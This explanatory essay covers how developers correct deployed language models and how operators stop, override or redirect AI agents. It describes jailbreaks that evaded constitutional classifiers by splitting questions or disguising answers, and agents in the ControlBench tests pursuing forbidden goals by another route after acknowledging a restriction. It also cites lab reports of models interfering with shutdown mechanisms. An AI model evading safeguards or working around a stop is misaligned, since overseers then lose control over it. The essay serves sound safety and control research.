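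The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers checked questions and answers separately. It reduced the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also required 23.7% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations sampled from the company's website. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be 50% higher.

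*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around this version. An attacker could break a harmful question into harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble them, or have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Like some attacks on web firewalls, both work because the filter interprets a message differently from the program behind it.

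The attacks made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that do less damage.

They developed the replacement in three steps:

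1. An *exchange classifier* reads each answer together with the question, as the model writes it. It made disguises easier to recognise, but cost about 50% more than the earlier version.
2. A smaller classifier screens everything first and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Since it doesn't refuse anything by itself, it can afford many false alarms.
3. A *probe* takes over the first screening. It calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the main model and converts it into a probability of harm. It costs very little because the model has already calculated those numbers.

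In the second step, the smaller classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If checking an exchange with the larger classifier alone takes 1 unit of compute, the two together take an average of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The smaller classifier accounts for 77% of this because it checks every exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each system by paying people to attack it. They recorded a serious vulnerability when an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

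| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | About two-thirds of the exchange classifier's |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | The standard of comparison |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 5.4 times lower |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | More than 40 times lower |

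Anthropic estimates that the final system added about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, or about 500 refusals in a million harmless conversations instead of 3,800.

The evidence on compute and refusals is stronger than the evidence on security. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts isn't clearly better than two in 226,000, because such small numbers vary by chance and the questions and payments changed between tests. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, one method that works for most questions in a field, against the final system. Experts outside the paid programme had found some against the two-classifier system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

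### Thresholds and choice of model

Operators can change a classifier's threshold without retraining anything. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. If a new kind of attack appears, a company can lower the threshold immediately and accept more refusals until it has a better classifier. For a service with a million harmless conversations a day, raising the refusal rate from 0.05% to 0.5% would add 4,500 refusals a day. This may be acceptable for a week if the attack helps people make weapons, but probably not if it only makes the model swear.

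Engineers can also use a setting to choose which model answers a request. If the previous model is still running on enough machines, they can roll back by sending requests to it. Otherwise they have to load it first. OpenAI says its rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

An old version of software may not suit the new inputs, as Knight Capital found. Developers may have written the current prompt for the new model, and the old model may respond to it differently. They can reduce this risk by storing the weights, prompt and thresholds as one version and restoring them together.

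### Adding a vector to the model's internal values

*Activation steering* changes the numbers a model calculates as it writes, without changing its weights. At each layer, the model represents every token by a *vector*, a list of numbers. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors, so adding a vector in a concept's direction can make the model write more about that concept.

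Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, describe a simple way to find the direction, called difference-in-means. One averages the vectors from texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average from texts that don't, and scales the result to a length of 1. If h is the vector for a token, w the direction and α the strength of the intervention, the steered vector is:

h′ = h + αw

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show one step. Suppose the average vector for texts about bridges is (3, 1, 2) and the average vector for other texts is (0, 1, −2).

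1. The difference is (3, 0, 4). Its length is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, so w = (0.6, 0, 0.8).
2. While the model answers a question about cooking, the vector for one token is h = (1, 2, −1).
3. With α = 5, the program adds (3, 0, 4), which gives h′ = (4, 2, 3).
4. The remaining layers use h′ in place of h, and the program does the same for the next token.

Multiplying a vector by w, number by number, and adding up the products measures how strongly the vector points towards bridges. The sum is −0.2 for h and 4.8 for h′. The increase is 5, the value of α, so α controls the strength of the change. Setting α to 0 restores the original model.

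Wu and colleagues compared steering with other methods on two small models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. For each of 500 concepts, they tried to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The total was the harmonic mean of the three, which punishes any low score. An answer with 2, 1 and 1 points gets 1.2, but one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. Averaged over the two sets of concepts tested on each model, the scores were:

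| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Training small changes to the internal values (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Training all the weights | 0.68 | Not tested |
| Training a small set of extra weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Best steering method (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

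On the larger model, a written instruction scored twice as high as the best steering method, which was Wu and colleagues' own. Increasing α also consistently made the model worse at following its instructions.

The weakest method in the table uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to break a model's internal values into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Another program then gives each feature a label, such as "bridges". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the method's low scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation on the same benchmark. They chose and labelled the features with a method that learns from labelled examples, and came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA. This largely restores the case for sparse autoencoders, although LoRA had scored below prompting.

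The benchmark measures how well each method adds a concept. Developers more often want to remove a behaviour such as flattery, and the methods might rank differently for that. The scores also don't measure an advantage of steering, which is that users can't stop the program from adding a vector by talking to the model, whereas they can try to talk it out of its instructions.

### Further training

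Further training, or *fine-tuning*, continues adjusting the model's weights using new examples. It is the usual way to make a lasting correction, but it takes time to collect examples, train the model and test the result. Developers also can't confine the effect to one kind of answer, because the same weights contribute to many answers. OpenAI's update, which was a form of further training, was meant to make the model more helpful but also made it flatter people.

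LoRA, a fine-tuning method, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so developers can undo the change by removing the additional weights. After full fine-tuning, they can restore the original model only if they kept a copy of its weights.

### Editing a single fact

Retraining a model to correct a single fact seems excessive, so researchers have looked for ways to change just that fact in the weights. ROME, a well-known method from 2022, finds the part of the network that contributes most to the model's output about a subject and changes the weights there. Researchers reported success rates close to 100% in early tests of such methods.

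In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked these claims under more realistic conditions. They collected 19,249 questions from existing tests of general knowledge and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. One question was whom the photographer Grete Stern had married, and the correct answer is Horacio Coppola. After a successful edit, the model should also give this answer when asked for the name of her spouse, and its answer about when London's clock tower was built should stay the same.

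After a single edit, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the right answer 38.5% of the time on average over six methods, against about 96% in earlier evaluations. The best method, a form of fine-tuning called FT-M, reached 61%, and ROME reached 59%. Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b showed similar drops. Yang and colleagues traced most of the difference to two flaws in the earlier tests:

- The tests gave the model the correct answer one token at a time and asked only for the next token. If the model would have begun with the wrong first name, the test replaced it with "Horacio" and then gave credit for "Coppola".
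- The tests cut off each answer at the length of the correct one. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an edited model correctly began with "April 1st" but went on to say "ends at noon on April 2nd". The cut hid the second part.

The second flaw had a large effect. In a test of Llama-3-8b on 3,000 of the questions, ROME's success rate was 95% when the model's answer was cut short and 48% when the model could finish it.

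Owners of a deployed model would have to make many corrections over time, so Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. The average success rate fell to about 9%. FT-M had the highest rate, about 40%, but it damaged the models badly. On a measure of how much unrelated knowledge survived, it scored 7% on Llama-2-7b-chat, 20% on Mistral-7b and 0.4% on Llama-3-8b. GRACE, which stores its edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated knowledge, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

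Yang and colleagues used a method called MEMIT to insert 100 facts into Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20. Each new batch damaged the earlier ones and was less successful than the one before. An ordinary software patch can also break an earlier one, but programmers can usually find the conflict by reading both patches, which nobody can do with changes to a model's weights.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer editing methods may do better. For now, developers who need to correct a fact can put the correct version in the prompt or give the model a document to consult. Yang and colleagues say this may work better for answering questions, though they didn't test it.

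### Choosing a route

| Route | Speed | Precision | Side effects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours or less | Low: the model may apply an instruction too widely or ignore it | Can change answers on other subjects | Restore the old text |
| Classifier | Immediate for a threshold, slower for a new classifier | Fairly high for a topic that developers can describe | Refuses some harmless requests and adds computing costs | Change the threshold or turn it off |
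| Steering | Immediate once someone has found the vector | Aims at one concept but often misses | The model follows instructions less well | Set α to 0 |
| Rollback | About a day at OpenAI | None: removes the whole update | Loses the update's improvements | Install the update again |
| Further training | Slowest | Moderate | Can change unrelated behaviour | Return to saved weights |
| Editing a fact | Quick to apply, slower to check | High in aim, low in results | Repeated edits damage other knowledge | Return to saved weights |

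Changing the prompt is the best first choice for correcting most faults in a model's behaviour. It was the most effective method in Wu and colleagues' tests, it costs almost nothing, and developers can undo it. It is a poor choice against people trying to defeat it, since they can write text that counteracts it. A classifier is better against them because it can block a dangerous answer even after an attacker has got the model to write it.

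Rollback suits a fault that appeared with a recent update. Developers can use it before they know which change caused the fault. OpenAI, for example, restored the old model while it was still investigating. Rollback can't fix a fault that every earlier version also had. In that case, developers have to retrain the model and can use a prompt or a classifier in the meantime.

All of these routes depend on who runs the model. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for every user because it controlled the computers that ran the model. Anyone can download Llama-3-8b, the model that Yang and colleagues edited, and run a private copy. If its maker later finds a fault, the company can publish better weights, but it can't install them on other people's machines, change those people's prompts or make them use a classifier.

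## Stopping, overriding and redirecting an AI agent

An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. A company might give one tools to read files, run commands and send e-mails, then ask it to prepare the accounts. A chatbot's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can delete a file before anyone reads its output. Its operators therefore need to be able to stop it partway through a task, overrule a single action, or give it different work.

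### Three accounts of a controllable system

Kieseberg and colleagues start from the assumption that no AI system should be considered trustworthy. Most official guidelines list explainability among the qualities of a trustworthy system, but Kieseberg and colleagues expect developers to choose powerful models over explainable ones, and sometimes they agree with that choice. For example, they would not accept a cancer detector that was ten percentage points less accurate in return for explanations. In a shorter article, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger reduce the idea to two requirements: controls that detect when a system strays too far from its target or typical behaviour, and a way for operators to recalibrate it or shut it down. Neither requires an explanation of the fault, just as people notice a severe stomach upset without understanding digestion.

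Their simpler methods include a *sanity check*, which rejects results that can't be right, such as a diagnosis of testicular cancer in a biological woman. A second model, trained on different data, can set limits for plausible results, and a process without AI can take over if the model fails. Their most controversial suggestion is a deliberate backdoor through which operators could shut down a system that was out of control. They concede that most security researchers would call this a weakness, since an attacker who found the backdoor could use it too. A password-protected shutdown command is safer, so a backdoor is worth the risk only if the system might lock out its own operators, as in their example of military software that strengthens its own defences.

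Two international standards bodies published a more exact account, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200. In it, controllability is the property that lets a controller, who may be a person or another external agent, intervene in how the system functions. A system has to meet two conditions:

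- It can represent its states to the controller well enough for her to control it.
- It can accept and execute her instructions, and these change its state.

ISO/IEC recommends that engineers choose states that last long enough to test, that qualified people can observe, and that a defined operation can bring about. For an agent, "waiting for approval to send an e-mail" would be a good choice. A system is "out of control" if it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or execute feasible instructions. A broken network connection can cause this without any resistance from the system.

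The ISO/IEC specification also covers the *transfer of control*, in which one controller releases a set of control points (its term for intervention points) and another takes them over. For example, when an automatic monitor hands an agent to a human operator, nobody is in control if the monitor releases the control points before the operator takes over, and the two may issue conflicting instructions if the monitor doesn't release them. The specification therefore allows the takeover to include a confirmation.

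Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, concentrate on what happens after an instruction arrives. They call a system controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain it while it runs, and if it stays as useful as before when there are no such signals. They set five requirements:

- *Authority*: instructions have a clear order of priority, and a safety constraint prevails over the task.
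- *Interruptibility*: a stop takes effect in time and also ends attempts to reach the same goal by another route.
- *Runtime enforceability*: the controls bind the system while it is in use, and don't just encourage good behaviour through training.
- *Persistence*: a restriction stays in force through long tasks, exchanges of many messages, the use of tools and hostile inputs.
- *Auditability*: the system records each intervention so that people can examine it later.

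An agent that halts whenever an operator tells it to would meet ISO/IEC's second condition, but it would fail the test of persistence if it resumed the forbidden work ten minutes later with a different tool.

### A stop the model reads and a stop around the model

Suppose an operator types "Stop now" while an agent is working. In the simplest arrangement, her message is added to the text that the model processes, as a system prompt is. This makes the model more likely to write that it is stopping and request no more tools, but doesn't guarantee it. Other parts of the text may lead the model to continue, especially if the agent has read a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions. If the text grows too long, the software may also shorten it and drop the message. And if the model is waiting for a long command to finish, it won't process the message until afterwards.

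The operator can instead act on the software around the model. Her options don't depend on what the model writes, but each has gaps:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the process that runs the agent | All further requests from that copy | Commands already under way, and other copies of the agent |
| Withdraw its credentials, the passwords and keys it uses | Access to outside services | Work on local files, and access to services that accept a key until it expires |
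| Refuse its tool calls | Any action she chooses, while others go on | Actions that don't pass through the program that refuses them |

Redirecting an agent is harder to enforce than stopping it. The operator can block the tools that the old task needs, but she can't force the model to do the new task well. Similarly, Schneider's monitors could halt a seller's program but couldn't make it deliver the goods. The operator can enforce an override only if another program can carry out the substitute action, such as sending a standard reply in place of the agent's.

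### One tool call through an enforcement layer

*AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) proposes a layer of software between the model and the application that uses it. This layer, a supervisor in control theory terms, would observe the agent throughout a task, take the task's history into account, and change what happens next.

Suppose a shop's agent handles complaints and has three tools, which look up orders, issue refunds and send e-mails. A customer writes that her $80 lamp arrived broken. The call then goes through these steps:

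1. The model writes a request, in a fixed format, for a refund of $80 on order 4417. This is only text, so no money has moved.
2. The program that runs the agent passes the request to the layer. The layer checks whether an operator has set a stop flag, which it stores outside the model's text.
3. The layer looks up the order in the shop's own records and finds that the customer paid $80 and has had no refund. It doesn't rely on anything the model wrote about the order.
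4. It applies the shop's rules and permits the call.
5. It adds the key for the payment service, which the model has never received, and sends the request.
6. It records the request, the decision and the new total of refunds, and returns the result to the model as text.

The checks in steps 2 to 4 could look like this:

```
if stopped:
    refuse
else if call is a refund and refunded[order] + amount > paid[order]:
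    refuse
else if call is a refund and amount > 200:
    ask a person
else:
    carry out the call
```

If the model requests the same refund again, the layer refuses because the total would be $160 for an $80 lamp. It refuses whether the model made a mistake or a customer persuaded it. If an operator sets the stop flag, the layer refuses every later call, even if the model's text no longer mentions the stop.

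However, the agent could get around the third check by refunding a $600 order in three payments of $200, none of which needs approval. The shop should have compared the order's total refunds with the limit. Gaps like this are why Cruz wants the layer to use the history of a task and not only the latest step. The shop also can't use these rules to check whether the lamp was broken.

Giving the agent another tool could undo all of this. If the agent could run any command on the shop's server, it might find a copy of the payment key in a settings file and use it directly. As with any supervisor, the guarantee holds only if every relevant action has to pass through the layer and the agent can't alter that layer.

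Cruz describes Adaptive Focus Memory as an early example of such a layer. The program chooses and compresses the information that the model receives during a task. This is an intervention, but it enforces no rule about which tools the agent may use. AgentSpec, which Sun helped develop and Li and colleagues cite, is closer to the shop's layer because it is designed to enforce user-defined rules while an agent runs.

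### A test on 900 tasks

Li and colleagues measured how often an agent goes on with something it should not do. They used OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model. Their benchmark, ControlBench, contains 900 tasks, with 150 in each of six categories:

- establishing lasting access to a system
- tampering with software that others rely on
- running unauthorised commands
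- extracting hidden instructions
- evading rules or monitoring
- gathering information about internal systems

Each task has an objective, a restriction, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for judging the result. Language models used known methods of bypassing safeguards to produce a large pool of candidate tasks, then scored them. People revised the candidates and chose the final set. Each agent worked in an isolated container, where Li and colleagues had planted fake passwords and keys for it to find.

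Another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged the complete record of each run, including the tool calls. It could count a run as a failure if the agent did something dangerous, such as reading a file of passwords, even if the agent ended with a refusal. This is a sensible rule for agents, because a refusal at the end doesn't undo earlier actions.

Li and colleagues tested the plain agent and two versions with added *skills*, which are packages of guidance for particular situations. The first version used safety skills from OpenClaw's public directory. The second, AutoSkills, started with nine safety rules and wrote new ones after runs that had gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. At the start of each session it chose up to eight relevant rules. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent failed to yield:

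| Tasks | Plain agent | Public safety skills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Establishing lasting access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The public skills prevented about 45 of roughly 567 failures. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a caution, and then pursued the same goal another way. A filter that read only the agent's messages would have missed much of this.

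Even the small improvement is uncertain. The plain agent had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the others had ten minutes and up to five retries. It also ran in a different computing environment. The extra time and retries may have given the plain agent more chances to do harm, so the skills may have helped less than the figures suggest. The 58% and 59% results differ by only nine tasks, too few to show which set of skills is better.

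The 63% also doesn't measure how often agents ignore a stop button. In one published example, the user asks the agent to add a key that gives permanent remote access, under the pretext of a security audit. In another, the user asks it to collect the company's real passwords for software services so that someone can black them out in screenshots. In both, the request itself is the problem, and nobody interrupts a task that began innocently. Li and colleagues include stop signals among their restrictions but don't report a separate failure rate for them. A set of 900 dangerous tasks also doesn't show whether a controlled agent stays useful for ordinary work, which is the other half of their definition.

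The result is most informative about instructions that a model reads. AutoSkills writes its rules in plain English and inserts them into a file of instructions for the agent, so they are only advice. None of the three versions had a stop that would bind all later actions. Li and colleagues propose a full layer that would do this, with functions for setting priorities, monitoring, intervening and keeping records, but they didn't build or test it. Their experiment therefore supports the case for enforcing rules but doesn't show how well their design would work.

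An enforced rule would probably help with some of these tasks much more than others. A layer that blocked all changes to the file listing who may log in would stop the fake security audit, whatever the pretext. Gathering information, the category with the most failures, is harder to restrict. In one of these tasks, the agent reads a computer's internal messages to diagnose a faulty driver. An honest technician would do the same, so a rule against it would block useful repairs.

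Li and colleagues argue that better training won't eventually make outside control unnecessary, because training shapes what a model usually does, while control is for when that isn't good enough. This is persuasive for stopping an agent, since a stop flag is easy to add and works however the model was trained. But only the model's own behaviour can protect people where nobody can write an exact rule, so the control layer doesn't reduce the need for good training.

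### Learning to avoid interruption

An agent may also learn to avoid being stopped. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its choices to get more of them. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it, although nobody intended this. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied which learning methods have this fault. They treated an interruption as someone overriding the agent's choice of action.

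Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, give different results. Both keep a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After taking action a in situation s, receiving reward r and arriving in situation s′, they update the estimate:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

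Here α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Q-learning uses the highest value among the actions b available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for 6 points or go outside for none. Once outside, it can carry in a box for 10 points or come back empty-handed for none. It rains on half the days, and on those days an operator overrides the robot and makes it come back empty-handed. Let γ be 1, and ignore the random moves that such programs make to explore.

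1. Both methods learn that carrying in a box is worth 10 and coming back empty-handed is worth 0.
2. Q-learning values going outside at 0 + 10 = 10, because carrying is the best action available there. This is more than 6, so the robot goes outside.
3. Sarsa uses 10 on dry days and 0 on wet ones, so its estimate settles around 5. This is less than 6, so the robot stays indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

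Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa are safely interruptible by their definition. In the example, the modified Sarsa would use the action the robot would have chosen if nobody had overridden it.

The result depends on how engineers record the interruption. If the operator switches the robot off while it is carrying a box, and the program records this as "carried a box, received 0 points", the estimate for carrying falls to about 5 under both methods, and the Q-learning robot stays indoors too. The robot also needs enough uninterrupted trips to learn what carrying a box is worth.

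An agent built on a language model usually doesn't change its weights while it works, so being stopped once doesn't train it to avoid being stopped again. But if developers rewarded only finished tasks during its earlier training, that training may have favoured any behaviour that gets tasks finished, including working around a stop. An agent trained this way could work around a stop without ever having been stopped before, if it can predict that stopping would leave the task undone. In some laboratory tests, language models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task, though the results varied with the model and the wording of its instructions.

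This is another reason to put the stop outside the model and to keep the stop flag, rules and keys where the agent can't change them. An agent trained without an incentive to avoid interruption would be safer still, because it wouldn't search for gaps in these controls.

### Can anyone control a much more capable system?

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control advanced AI and can at best hope for "Safer AI". He focuses on what he considers the worst case, a self-improving system far more intelligent than people. He accepts that people can fully control a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses.

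To show what control might mean, he imagines a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of the highway |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place |
| Aligned | Infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no command and takes the passenger to the gym, because exercise would do her good |

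Yampolskiy concludes that neither keeping people in charge nor letting the machine decide what is best provides both control and safety. People may give contradictory or malicious orders, but they are no longer in charge if the machine decides.

This shows that control doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. A car's brakes can stop it even though a reckless driver may misuse them. Yampolskiy asks for much more than the ability to stop a system, because he thinks partial safety isn't enough when human extinction is possible. He also focuses on the worst case. If people could control the most capable system imaginable, they could control simpler ones, but failing to control it would be little evidence that they couldn't control an agent that handles refunds. He allows that some kinds of control are probably possible in some situations. He also says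 that nobody has proved the general problem solvable, but that doesn't prove it unsolvable.

In his example, cutting the power is easy to enforce but dangerous on a highway, while finding a safe place to stop relies on the system that someone is trying to stop. Engineers can combine the two methods, for example by telling an agent to finish or undo its current database change and ending its process if it hasn't done so within 30 seconds.

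*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) has more limited aims. It sets research priorities, drawing on an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, and it doesn't claim that anyone has solved the problem. For current systems, it calls for more reliable off-switches, procedures for replacing a harmful output with a safe one, and ways to measure how far people are in control. It notes that shutting down a system that is driving a car, for example, requires another system to take over.

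For systems that might actively resist control, they recommend research into several kinds of protection:

- *Corrigibility* means that an agent lets authorised people shut it down or change its goals.
- *Containment* keeps a risky system in and intruders out.
- Weaker models that people trust can monitor a stronger one that they don't.
- An AI that has no goals of its own can estimate the risk of each action an agent proposes and block the dangerous ones.

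Song and colleagues also suggest combining such methods and estimating their joint chance of success. If one safeguard misses 10% of dangerous actions and another misses 5%, together they miss 0.5%, provided their failures are independent. The failures may not be independent if the agent is looking for a way around both safeguards, or if the safeguards share a weakness.

They cite Ashby's law as a limit on all this, saying that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls to guarantee safety. But the law doesn't cover a complete shutdown, as the online shop showed. A simple switch can stop a very complex agent if it cuts off everything the agent is using.

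### Stopping a component and stopping a process

Switching off an AI agent may not stop everything it has set in motion. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that switching off a model on known machines is often a practical and effective safeguard, but they distinguish this from stopping the wider process in which the model takes part.

Suppose a retailer's agent forecasts demand and orders stock. The staff discover that its forecasts are ten times too high and shut it down, but a second copy in another data centre keeps ordering. Suppliers' software has already accepted the earlier orders, and the warehouse's planning program is hiring lorries to collect them. The staff have stopped one component, but to stop the whole process they also have to find the second copy, cancel the orders and correct the warehouse's plan.

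Sienicki and Sienicki name six factors that determine whether people can intervene:

- whether they can observe what the system is doing
- whether they can locate the process responsible
- whether someone has the authority to act
- whether they can isolate or interrupt the right parts
- how much depends on the system
- whether there is an independent fallback

They don't claim to measure these factors or give a formula for combining them, and some factors have mixed effects. For example, a spare system that works without the agent makes the agent easier to stop, but spare copies of the agent make it harder to stop.

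A better switch can't fix the retailer's dependence on its agent. If the agent processes 2,000 orders a day and the remaining staff can process 300, each day without it leaves 1,700 orders unprocessed. The managers can stop it at any time but will be reluctant to, and more reluctant each year as employees who know the old method leave or lose practice. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping independent fallback systems, retaining people with the necessary skills and testing the transition. The retailer could test it by switching the agent off for one morning a month, which would also reveal any copy still running. An enforcement layer also helps, because staff can block the agent's orders to suppliers while letting the rest of its work continue.

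Detection has to come early enough, but people don't always need a full explanation before intervening. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a warning sign can trigger automatic limits. A rule that no order may exceed three times last year's quantity would have held back the retailer's orders before anyone knew the forecasts were wrong. A late stop prevents further harm but doesn't undo earlier effects, as Cloudflare found when it halted the task that was deleting its customers' prefixes.

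Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often these obstacles prevent a shutdown. They are also writing about risks to civilisation, most of which depend on capabilities or conditions that may never arise. But the obstacles are ordinary, and a company can check for all six before it deploys an agent.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

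- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A typed request that a model might ignore would hardly count as such a procedure. ISO/IEC likewise calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, since an overseer can do little if the system doesn't show its state or carry out instructions. But a company with a stop button may still be unable to manage without the system.

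The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and medical devices. An agent that only answers a shop's complaints would normally fall outside Article 14, so its owner would have to decide how to stop it without guidance from the Act.
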